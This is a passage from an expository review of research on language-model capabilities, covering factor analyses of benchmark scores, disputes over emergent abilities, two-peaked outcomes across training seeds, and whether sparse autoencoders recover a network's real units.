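Researchers have tried to count capabilities by using factor analysis to identify the continuous factors behind benchmark scores. Published counts range from one to eight. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and a narrower one (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2024). Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). Kearns used five (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2025), and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found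 eight (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

| Study | Networks | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Comparison with random data | One factor, with 75% of all variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tests, mostly from one exam-style benchmark | Started from theories of human ability, which did not fit | A general factor with 65.6% of the variance, and one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
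| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with 82% of the variance together |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Comparison with random data | Five factors, either one dominant or three large |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factors that each explain more than one test's worth of variance, up to 85% in total | Eight uncorrelated factors |

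The figures for Ilić and Gignac come from Kearns's summary. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 networks from a public leaderboard and removed those that largely duplicated others. They then tried to fit separate factors for abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not divide this way. The general factor in their final factor model affected every test.

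The smaller studies had few cases for the number of quantities they estimated. Burnell and colleagues estimated 81 loadings, the numbers that link tests to factors, from 29 networks, 17 of which came from two developers. Their three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they had expected with so few networks. They therefore repeated the analysis with a method that works better on small samples, and again found three factors. Maimon and colleagues say that their eight factors balance statistical support and ease of interpretation, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

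### Why the counts differ

The choice of networks affects how strong a general factor looks. In the worked example with bell-curve skill, skill and error each had a variance of 1, so any two tests correlated at 0.5. If the evaluator included only networks of similar skill, so that the variance in skill was 0.25, the correlation would fall to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. Burnell and colleagues' networks ranged from 410 million to 530 billion weights, and such a wide range tends to make a general factor look stronger.

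Researchers can also find only the factors that their tests bring out. The analysis treats anything that affects a single test as error, so several tests must share a factor for it to appear. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor rested mainly on four tasks that measure how well a network predicts or judges ordinary text. Networks trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on this factor and higher on reasoning. If the study had used only question-and-answer tests, it would probably have missed this difference.

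Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in ten benchmarks, then gave ten networks several psychological tests, including puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version of these puzzles had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), but they correlated at 0.87 with another test of abstract visual reasoning. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six networks, but it suggests that a wider set of tests might have produced a second factor.

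Another choice concerns how to describe the factors after finding them. The same correlations fit many sets of factors, and researchers choose among them by a procedure called rotation. Suppose there are two mathematics tests and two language tests. Tests of the same type correlate at 0.58, and tests of different types at 0.40. At least three descriptions fit these figures exactly:

1. Every test has a loading of 0.7 on a general ability. A second factor, on which mathematics tests load at 0.3 and language tests at −0.3, represents a leaning towards one subject or the other.
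2. There are two uncorrelated skills. The mathematics tests load at 0.71 on the first and 0.28 on the second, and the language tests do the reverse.
3. There are two skills that correlate at 0.69, and each test depends on only one of them, with a loading of 0.76.

In the first description, the general ability accounts for 84% of the variation that the tests share. In the second, each skill accounts for half. An evaluator could therefore report one dominant capability or two equal ones from the same data. Maimon and colleagues required their skills to be uncorrelated, which rules out the third description, while Burnell and colleagues allowed correlations and found some as high as 0.51. But rotation can't explain every disagreement, because it doesn't change the number of factors, and Burnell and colleagues got very similar results when they did not let the factors correlate.

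Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook the size of the networks for a capability. Larger networks do better on almost every test, so researchers who ignore size may measure it and call it something else, such as "general ability". An ordinary factor analysis of the 4,395 networks produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was related to size. Kearns then rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the 100% maximum, and let size influence the factors directly. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

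In Kearns's comparison, the dominant factor broke up almost entirely because of the rescaling, not because of the size term. With the rescaled scores but without the size term, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Size accounted for just under half of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore matters a great deal, but the networks also have something else in common.

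Even a close relationship with network size wouldn't show that general capability is an illusion. Weightlifters who have trained for more hours tend to lift more in every event. Statistically removing the effect of training hours would make the events look less closely related, but the lifters who trained more would still be stronger. Similarly, if a larger network is better at many things because it is larger, size is the cause of a general capability. Removing the effect of size is useful for comparing networks of the same size, but it discards some of the best evidence for predicting what a much larger network will be able to do.

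Comparing how different studies group the same tests is a stricter check than counting factors. Burnell and colleagues and Maimon and colleagues only partly agree. Both put XSum, a test of summarising news articles, with reading comprehension. But mathematics problems fall under reasoning in the first study and under "precision and fidelity" in the second, along with a task of judging whether summaries are faithful. A test of whether networks repeat popular misconceptions falls under reasoning in the first and under following instructions in the second, although the two studies used different versions of it. Until the groupings match better across samples of networks and tests, "the reasoning capability" is still partly a name for the result of one particular analysis.

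### Factors between networks and parts within them

Even a factor that appeared in every study might not correspond to a part of any network, because factor analysis describes only differences between networks. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, quieter engines and more comfortable seats than cheap ones because the manufacturer spent more on each part. A factor analysis of car reviews would find a general factor of quality, but a mechanic who took a car apart would find no component that makes the other parts better.

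Training could have the same effect on networks. Suppose one set of attention patterns handles arithmetic and a separate set handles translation. If more data and computing power improve both, networks that are good at arithmetic will tend to be good at translation too. The analysis would yield one factor, even though disabling the arithmetic patterns in any network would not affect its translation.

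As well as suggesting parts that don't exist, a factor analysis can miss real ones. If every network in a sample relied equally on the same mechanism for tracking which noun a pronoun refers to, that mechanism wouldn't appear as a factor, even if it were essential to most of the tests, because the networks wouldn't differ in it.

A correlation between networks can be reversed within a single network. For example, the networks that write the longest reasoning before answering might also be the most accurate, while each of them writes its longest reasoning on the hardest questions, which it more often gets wrong. Someone who relied on the comparison between networks would then wrongly take long reasoning as a sign that a particular answer was likely to be right.

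Comparing people and networks on the same test shows how little a score reveals about the process behind it. Haznitrama and colleagues' volunteers solved about 43% of the pattern puzzles made of letters and symbols, whereas people in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture version. The networks generally did better with text than with pictures. Across all the tests, only two of the ten networks, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same things as people. The other eight showed no such agreement or tended towards the opposite pattern. Networks can also fail in different ways from one another. When searching the pictures of boxes, the stronger networks mostly lost track of which boxes they had already opened, while weaker ones more often misread the picture or named a box that didn't exist.

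To find out whether a factor corresponds to a part of a network, researchers have to intervene in individual networks. Kearns likewise notes that analyzing existing scores can't establish what causes them, and proposes experiments on the internal circuits linked to capabilities. If a single part produced general ability, weakening it should lower every test score in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. If weakening each part affected only a few tests, no single part would correspond to the factor. The factor could still help to predict how a new network would score on tests it hadn't taken, as long as its training was much like that of the networks in the sample.

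## Sudden jumps in ability and two-peaked results

A new network's scores are easier to predict from those of earlier networks if ability rises steadily with size. On some tests, ability seemed to rise suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger networks have it and smaller ones don't. Scores for such an ability stay near random guessing up to a critical size and then rise far above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A network with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

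### Whether the scoring makes the jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the pieces of text that a network produces one at a time, and the network has the same independent chance p of getting each token right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰, which is 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.8, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.90 when p is 0.99. As the network gets steadily better at producing tokens, its score for whole answers barely changes at first and then rises steeply.

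When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by counting the wrong tokens, the performance curves became much smoother. They also argued that short tests hide early progress. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

Berti and colleagues find this less convincing than it seems. A network that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, but it misses the true sum, 9724, by 7,000. They also point out that some of the smoothness comes from the graphs' logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. On a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, the jump remains even with partial credit.

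The first of these objections is the weakest. Counting wrong tokens may be a poor way to measure arithmetic, but it can still show that the answers were improving before any were fully correct. The translation result is a bigger problem for Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because all-or-nothing marking can't explain it.

Both ways of marking are useful. A customer who needs a working program cares whether the whole program runs, so a sudden rise in that score matters to them. But if the rise disappears under another reasonable score, it isn't good evidence of a gap between networks that have the ability and networks that lack it.

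### A threshold in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared networks by their training loss instead of their size. The loss measures how badly a network predicts the next token. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻²·², or about 11%.

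"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results on twelve benchmarks for networks with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, each tested at several checkpoints during training. Networks with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions; C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese; and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

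To check whether right-or-wrong marking had produced the threshold, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability that the network gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The threshold remained with both measures, although the Brier score had already been falling before it. That early fall could have happened without the network getting better at the questions. If a network gives 25% to the correct option and 75% to one wrong option, its Brier score is 1.125. Spreading the 75% evenly over three wrong options lowers the score to 0.75, but the correct option is no more likely.

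These results show a threshold but not a gap between two groups. Once the loss was below 2.2, scores climbed gradually. Income tax works similarly, since people who earn less than a certain amount pay nothing and those who earn slightly more pay only a little. The 2.2 figure also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, both of which Du and colleagues kept fixed. Elhady and colleagues later found two networks that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

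### The dispute since 2024

The networks in these early studies are now old, but the dispute continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Berti and colleagues review two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree about whether abilities jump suddenly. Sun and Wang analysed the scores of 1,186 networks on six benchmarks and of 4,569 networks on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, networks memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. This threshold and a similar one for network size also appeared in a continuous measure of loss.

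Both findings could be correct, because jumps at different network sizes can average out to a smooth rise, just as jumps at different points in training can. To test this, researchers have to train many networks of the same size.

### One recipe, two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues, whose question-forming networks followed either the grammatical rule or the word-order rule, did this on a larger scale with arithmetic. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They trained others to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. At each network size, they trained 200 networks for addition and 250 for counting, varying only the random seed within each task.

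At many sizes, the networks split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. Researchers usually train only one network per size, so their graph depends on which random seeds they happen to use. They will report a sudden jump if their small network fails and their larger one succeeds, but steady improvement with other seeds.

The most common score can jump even when the chance of success changes gradually. Suppose failing networks score 0% and succeeding networks score 90%. If 40% of the networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped like this, while the share of networks scoring above 20% and the average score of those networks rose more gradually.

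One change was sudden even across hundreds of seeds. The smallest networks trained on addition formed a single group that failed. A separate group that succeeded appeared only when the networks reached three layers in one series or a certain width in another. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most networks just above that minimum still failed, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably have estimated the minimum too high.

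They also scored the networks without marking answers right or wrong, and still found the two groups. For each answer, they took the loss on the worst token, then averaged these losses over all answers. Averaging over every token would have hidden the failures, because even a failing network gets most tokens right.

Even a continuous measure can turn one peak into two if it changes steeply in the middle of its range, as a test with equally hard questions can. The case for two groups is stronger here because they appeared in three different scores: the share of correct answers, the loss on the worst token and the lowest probability given to any correct token.

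### The test on a pretrained network

Training hundreds of large networks from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language network with half a billion weights, and replaced some of the weights near its output with random numbers. They made 80 copies this way and retrained each on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0%, and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher.

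They then applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on MMLU at the 10% mixture. The test plots the share of networks at or below each loss value, then finds the single-peaked distribution whose corresponding curve stays closest to this one. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. It is close to zero for a large sample with one peak and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the networks have one value and half have another. The test gave p < 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked population would produce a dip this large or larger in fewer than one sample in 1,000. But the loss on the training data had one smooth peak, so the retraining had not split the copies in every respect.

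### How close this comes to a taxon

These experiments are probably the best existing evidence of a taxon among neural networks, although nobody has run a taxometric test on them. All the networks in each comparison came from the same training recipe, so the experiments avoid the merged samples that make the autism studies hard to interpret. The researchers also didn't train some networks to succeed and others to fail, so the two groups aren't an obvious product of the design.

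Having too few runs can also make results look two-peaked. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports a similar split into good and collapsed results, but with only three to six runs per condition. Any three scores that aren't evenly spaced will look like a pair and an outlier. The paper treats its collapse rates as uncertain.

These results do not establish that capabilities in general are taxa. The clearest evidence comes from small networks doing artificial tasks. The 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B started with mostly the same weights, so they show how one network can turn out after retraining, and other networks may behave differently. The evidence for the larger 1.5-billion-weight version is less certain because the main text reports 80 copies for each mixture but the appendix reports 20.

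The split on MMLU also largely reflects answer format. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score near 0% means the network wasn't giving valid answers. The failing copies may have learned as much history and law as the others. The copies that gave valid answers still differed in how many they got right. The taxon, if there is one, may consist of networks that follow the answer format, as in the example of multiple-choice tests of attack-code skill.

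The two groups merge into one when a network is large enough, or sees enough examples, for nearly every run to succeed. Finding a taxon on one task at one network size is therefore weak evidence of whether today's largest networks also divide into two groups on that task.

### Looking for the change inside

A sharp division between scores doesn't show that the successful networks share a mechanism. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that score curves, sudden or smooth, can't establish emergence. They want researchers to find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour without referring to every weight. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise holds that the argument over metrics and loss thresholds misses the point, because an emergent ability arises from the interaction of many simple parts. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether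 the ability appears suddenly, since parts can also come to work together gradually.

The Pythia experiments provide some of the internal evidence that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns into earlier checkpoints. They also trained small networks on an artificial task in which each output depended on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the networks identified the relevant bits. When the researchers biased the attention patterns towards those bits, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once. The sudden drops therefore came mainly from the difficulty of learning which bits to attend to.

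In a second artificial task, learning changed from smooth to abrupt when the inputs were made longer, even though the rule for generating the data stayed the same. So whether a skill appears suddenly can depend on the length of the examples.

The Pythia results also make it less clear what counts as one skill. A single network became able to repeat different sequences at different times. For each sequence, Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 attention heads (the components that produce attention patterns) that helped the most when transplanted. Across seven networks, two different sequences had on average only six of the 16 heads in common, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The sequences therefore rely on some of the same heads, but a network doesn't seem to learn repetition as a single skill. The tasks were simple and the networks small, so stronger networks may learn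 harder skills differently.

Another study of small networks is weaker evidence of a real division. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespearean text one letter at a time, using five random seeds. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose quickly from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. Measures of how evenly correct and incorrect words were spread through the text changed at about the same time, but the loss did not change suddenly.

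Hong and Hong take the agreement between several continuous measures as evidence of a real transition. But Schaeffer's arithmetic applies here too, because a three-letter word is correct only if all three letters are. If accuracy per letter rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole word right rises from 0.13 to 0.73. A smooth improvement in spelling could therefore explain at least part of the apparent transition, and the measures would agree because they all depend on whole words.

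### Skills learned in units

If individual skills do arrive suddenly, the smooth fall in overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn many separate skills, which they called quanta, and that the overall curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps. Their model assumes that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that the frequency with which text requires a quantum falls as a power of its rank:

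$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here p_k is how often the k-th quantum is needed, n is how many quanta the network has learned, L(n) is its loss, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain if it learned them all. Suppose α = 1, so the second quantum is needed a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. A network that has learned ten quanta lacks the one it needs about 5.8% of the time. After 100 quanta, this falls to about 0.6%. Each quantum lowers the loss only a little, so the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

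The quantization model predicts a smooth total, but this isn't evidence for quanta, because gradual learning would produce one too. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a model without discrete units could be simpler. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time.

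Some later tests support the model. Michaud and colleagues had identified continuing numbered lists as a quantum in Pythia networks, and Baherwani and colleagues found that this skill appears abruptly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell whether two particular bits in a string were the same. The loss on each task dropped sharply, usually earlier for tasks that came up more often. The drop in the overall loss was about 23 times as wide as the drop on a typical task.

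In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues gave networks tasks that built on one another. When the simpler and more complex tasks came up about equally often, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When the complex tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned most of the complex ones first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the quanta a network learns may depend on its training data as well as on the task.

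They also tried to recover quanta from a network that had learned to turn digits into number words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". Their procedure stopped adding units when the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation they were analysing, and it found 13. A finer analysis used 22. As with latent classes, the count depends partly on when the researcher stops. The procedure also required every unit to be either on or off for each prediction, so it assumed discreteness in that part of the result. It put less constraint on when units appeared during training, and they still appeared in visible steps.

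Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their approach on ordinary language, where skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines. They also say researchers will need to check whether separate training runs produce the same quanta. If every run produced different ones, researchers could learn little about one network's quanta by studying another's, even if each network had learned its own in sudden steps.

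## Features inside networks as candidate units

Test scores, and the factors researchers extract from them, don't show which mechanisms a network uses. Examining the network's internals could settle this, provided they divide into parts in only one way. A chemist can distinguish two white powders that look the same by analysing their composition, because there is a standard list of elements. Researchers who study activations hope to find a comparable list for networks, and they call its items features.

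They don't agree on what a feature is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for applying the standards of causal inference to research on the insides of networks, distinguish four uses of the word:

- A feature may be a single neuron, which is one of the numbers in the activations. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- It may be a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. The direction that produces refusals is an example.
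- It may be an element of a dictionary, a long list of directions that a program has learned in order to rebuild the activations.
- It may be a component of a circuit, a small part of the network that drives a particular behaviour.

These definitions give very different counts. A layer with 768 neurons has 768 features on the first definition and infinitely many candidates on the second. On the third, the researcher sets the number when configuring the program that looks for features.

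### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual way to learn such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

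Here x is the list of activations for one piece of text. The encoder turns it into f, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. (Researchers call the entries "latents".) The decoder then adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its strength in f, to produce the reconstruction x̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

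The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty of this kind, a researcher could recombine the entries in endless ways and reconstruct the activations equally well, just as rotation in factor analysis gives many sets of factors for the same correlations. The claim that the entries are the network's own units therefore depends on the assumption that the network uses only a few units at a time.

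A common variant, TopK, has no penalty. It keeps the k strongest entries for each piece of text and sets the rest to zero. If k is 64, and the 64th strongest entry has a strength of 0.51 and the 65th has 0.50, the 64th counts as present and the 65th as absent. Like a pass mark, this procedure divides the entries whether or not there is a gap in the activations.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain a network's canonical units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and atomic (its items have no smaller parts). They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early language network, and two dictionaries for a newer one, Gemma 2 2B.

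Their first method, stitching, adds entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added entry reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, it repeats information already there, and the researchers can swap it for the entries it resembles. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, an entry counted as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

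By this rule, 657 entries in the 1,536-entry dictionary were new compared with the 768-entry one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. New entries also appeared at each further doubling up to 12,288 entries, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Some of the other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in a smaller one, as if they were compounds. The sparsity penalty can produce such compounds. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. If their directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination. The entry for "blue square" needs a strength of only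 √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore does better on the measure it was built to minimise, even though colour and shape were the real units.

Leask and colleagues looked for compound entries in a dictionary of 49,152 by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the entries' directions. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from an average of four items out of 2,304. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

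This is good evidence that the larger dictionaries aren't lists of atoms, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the researchers also chose the size of its list. Being able to rebuild the Einstein direction from others doesn't show that the network builds it that way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

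### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary listed a network's real units, training the autoencoder again from a different random seed should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger network, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia network, about 35% of entries appeared in just one dictionary.

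Many of the unshared entries made sense to a reader. For example, one run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the entry paired with it in the other run responded to odd characters inside longer words. A clear description therefore does not guarantee that the same entry would appear in another run.

Most entries either closely matched their partners or hardly matched them at all. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with 96 seeds on GPT-2. Many entries recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Disabling some of the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more than disabling four times as many unstable ones.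 The unstable entries tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

Although the individual directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Two surveyors could likewise describe the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along and away from a fence.

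Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the entries from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations almost as well. Researchers can therefore select for stability, but the selected entries may not be a complete list, since the procedure favours whatever the original autoencoders tended to find.

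### A failed search or nothing to find

Unstable dictionaries could mean that autoencoders are poor at finding a network's units, or that the network has none. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated artificial activations from 4,096 known directions, so the units existed by construction. Standard TopK autoencoders still learned different dictionaries, with an average similarity of 0.61 between matched entries. Instability therefore does not prove that a network has no units.

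They then changed the autoencoder to allow negative strengths, discourage overlap between entries that might be active together, and use a more powerful encoder. With all three changes, the average similarity on the artificial data rose to 0.999. On real activations from Pythia 160M, however, it was only 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the standard autoencoder and 0.87 for one changed only to allow negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mainly that training doesn't find the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

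The stability of features also depends heavily on the researcher's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one small Pythia network from three seeds. When they allowed 64 dictionary entries to be active at a time, 64% of the dictionary was stable across seeds. With 128 it was 56%, and with 256 only 3%. Most entries were hardly ever active with 256, but even among the others, only about 16% were stable. The network was the same throughout, so none of these percentages measures how far the network itself divides into units.

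Good reconstruction also does not show that the units are right. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the full version, but only 2% of entries closely matched between the two. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

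Stable results can also suggest natural divisions where none exist. Repeatedly sorting large samples of adults into three groups by height, using the same procedure, will produce nearly the same groups each time, even though height is continuous. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce entries with plausible descriptions.

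Some structure may be real without consisting of separate directions. Leask and colleagues mention a finding that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle. An autoencoder has to cover a circle with straight pieces, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders trained from different seeds may do this differently. The best description of the circle would be one two-dimensional feature, which a search for one-dimensional units would miss.

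Whether the individual units need to be identified depends on the use. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier can work with any set of axes that keeps the two groups separable, but editing one item of a network's knowledge requires the individual units.

### The case for real units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that networks do have atomic features and that earlier researchers misread the instability. They begin with a theorem that assumes every list of activations is exactly a sum of at most K directions from one dictionary, these directions are distinct enough to be recovered from the sum, and texts exist for every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations with K directions per text, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer. A smaller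 dictionary must use at least 2K directions for some texts.

The theorem doesn't show that a real network meets these conditions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could even be a reason to doubt the assumptions, and it is hard to believe that texts exist for every combination of features. They therefore derived testable predictions. If atoms exist, a small dictionary should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep them while adding rarer ones.

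They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had close counterparts in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't require sparsity, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

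Leask and colleagues treated entries in large dictionaries as compounds of entries in small ones. Peng and colleagues treat the entries in small dictionaries as the compounds, because a single entry in one 4,096-entry dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, while the largest dictionary had separate entries for these. Rewriting one dictionary's entries in terms of the other's can't show which account is right, because it works in both directions, just as green can be described as blue plus yellow, and yellow as green minus blue.

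Part of the disagreement may come from how many entries could be active at once. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active entries stayed between 35 and 44, whatever the dictionary's size. Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active entries from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. In one of their tests, an entry for words beginning with "a" faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in large ones. When they gave the smaller dictionaries the higher limit too, the entry no longer faded. Some of the splitting that looked like evidence against atoms may therefore result from too low a limit. But the evidence comes from only two embedding models, and networks that generate text could behave differently.

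The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives a more general reason to expect shared units:

1. Distant parts of the world affect one another only through a small amount of summary information, as the temperature of a gas summarises its molecules.
2. Different learners that need to predict the same world will find roughly the same summaries.
3. Many everyday human concepts are such summaries.
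4. A network trained on enough data about the world should therefore contain counterparts of many human concepts.

The first premise is most plausible for physical systems. It is less obvious that "deceptive" summarises anything in this way. Peng and colleagues support the second premise by pointing out that nearly all human languages have words for such things as knees, rivers and drinking, though humans also share bodies and needs that networks lack. Joshi and colleagues raise the difficulty that what a learner can discover depends on the differences it encounters. You can't tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one by looking at it or weighing it, only by bringing a magnet near. Likewise, if the mood of a text always changed with its topic, no method could separate the two. Learners with different data might then settle on different summaries of the same world.

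In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that pictures and texts record the same world, and that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. Larger networks are better at finding those representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions, so capable networks should end up with similar representations. They present evidence that the representations of language and vision networks become more alike as the networks improve.

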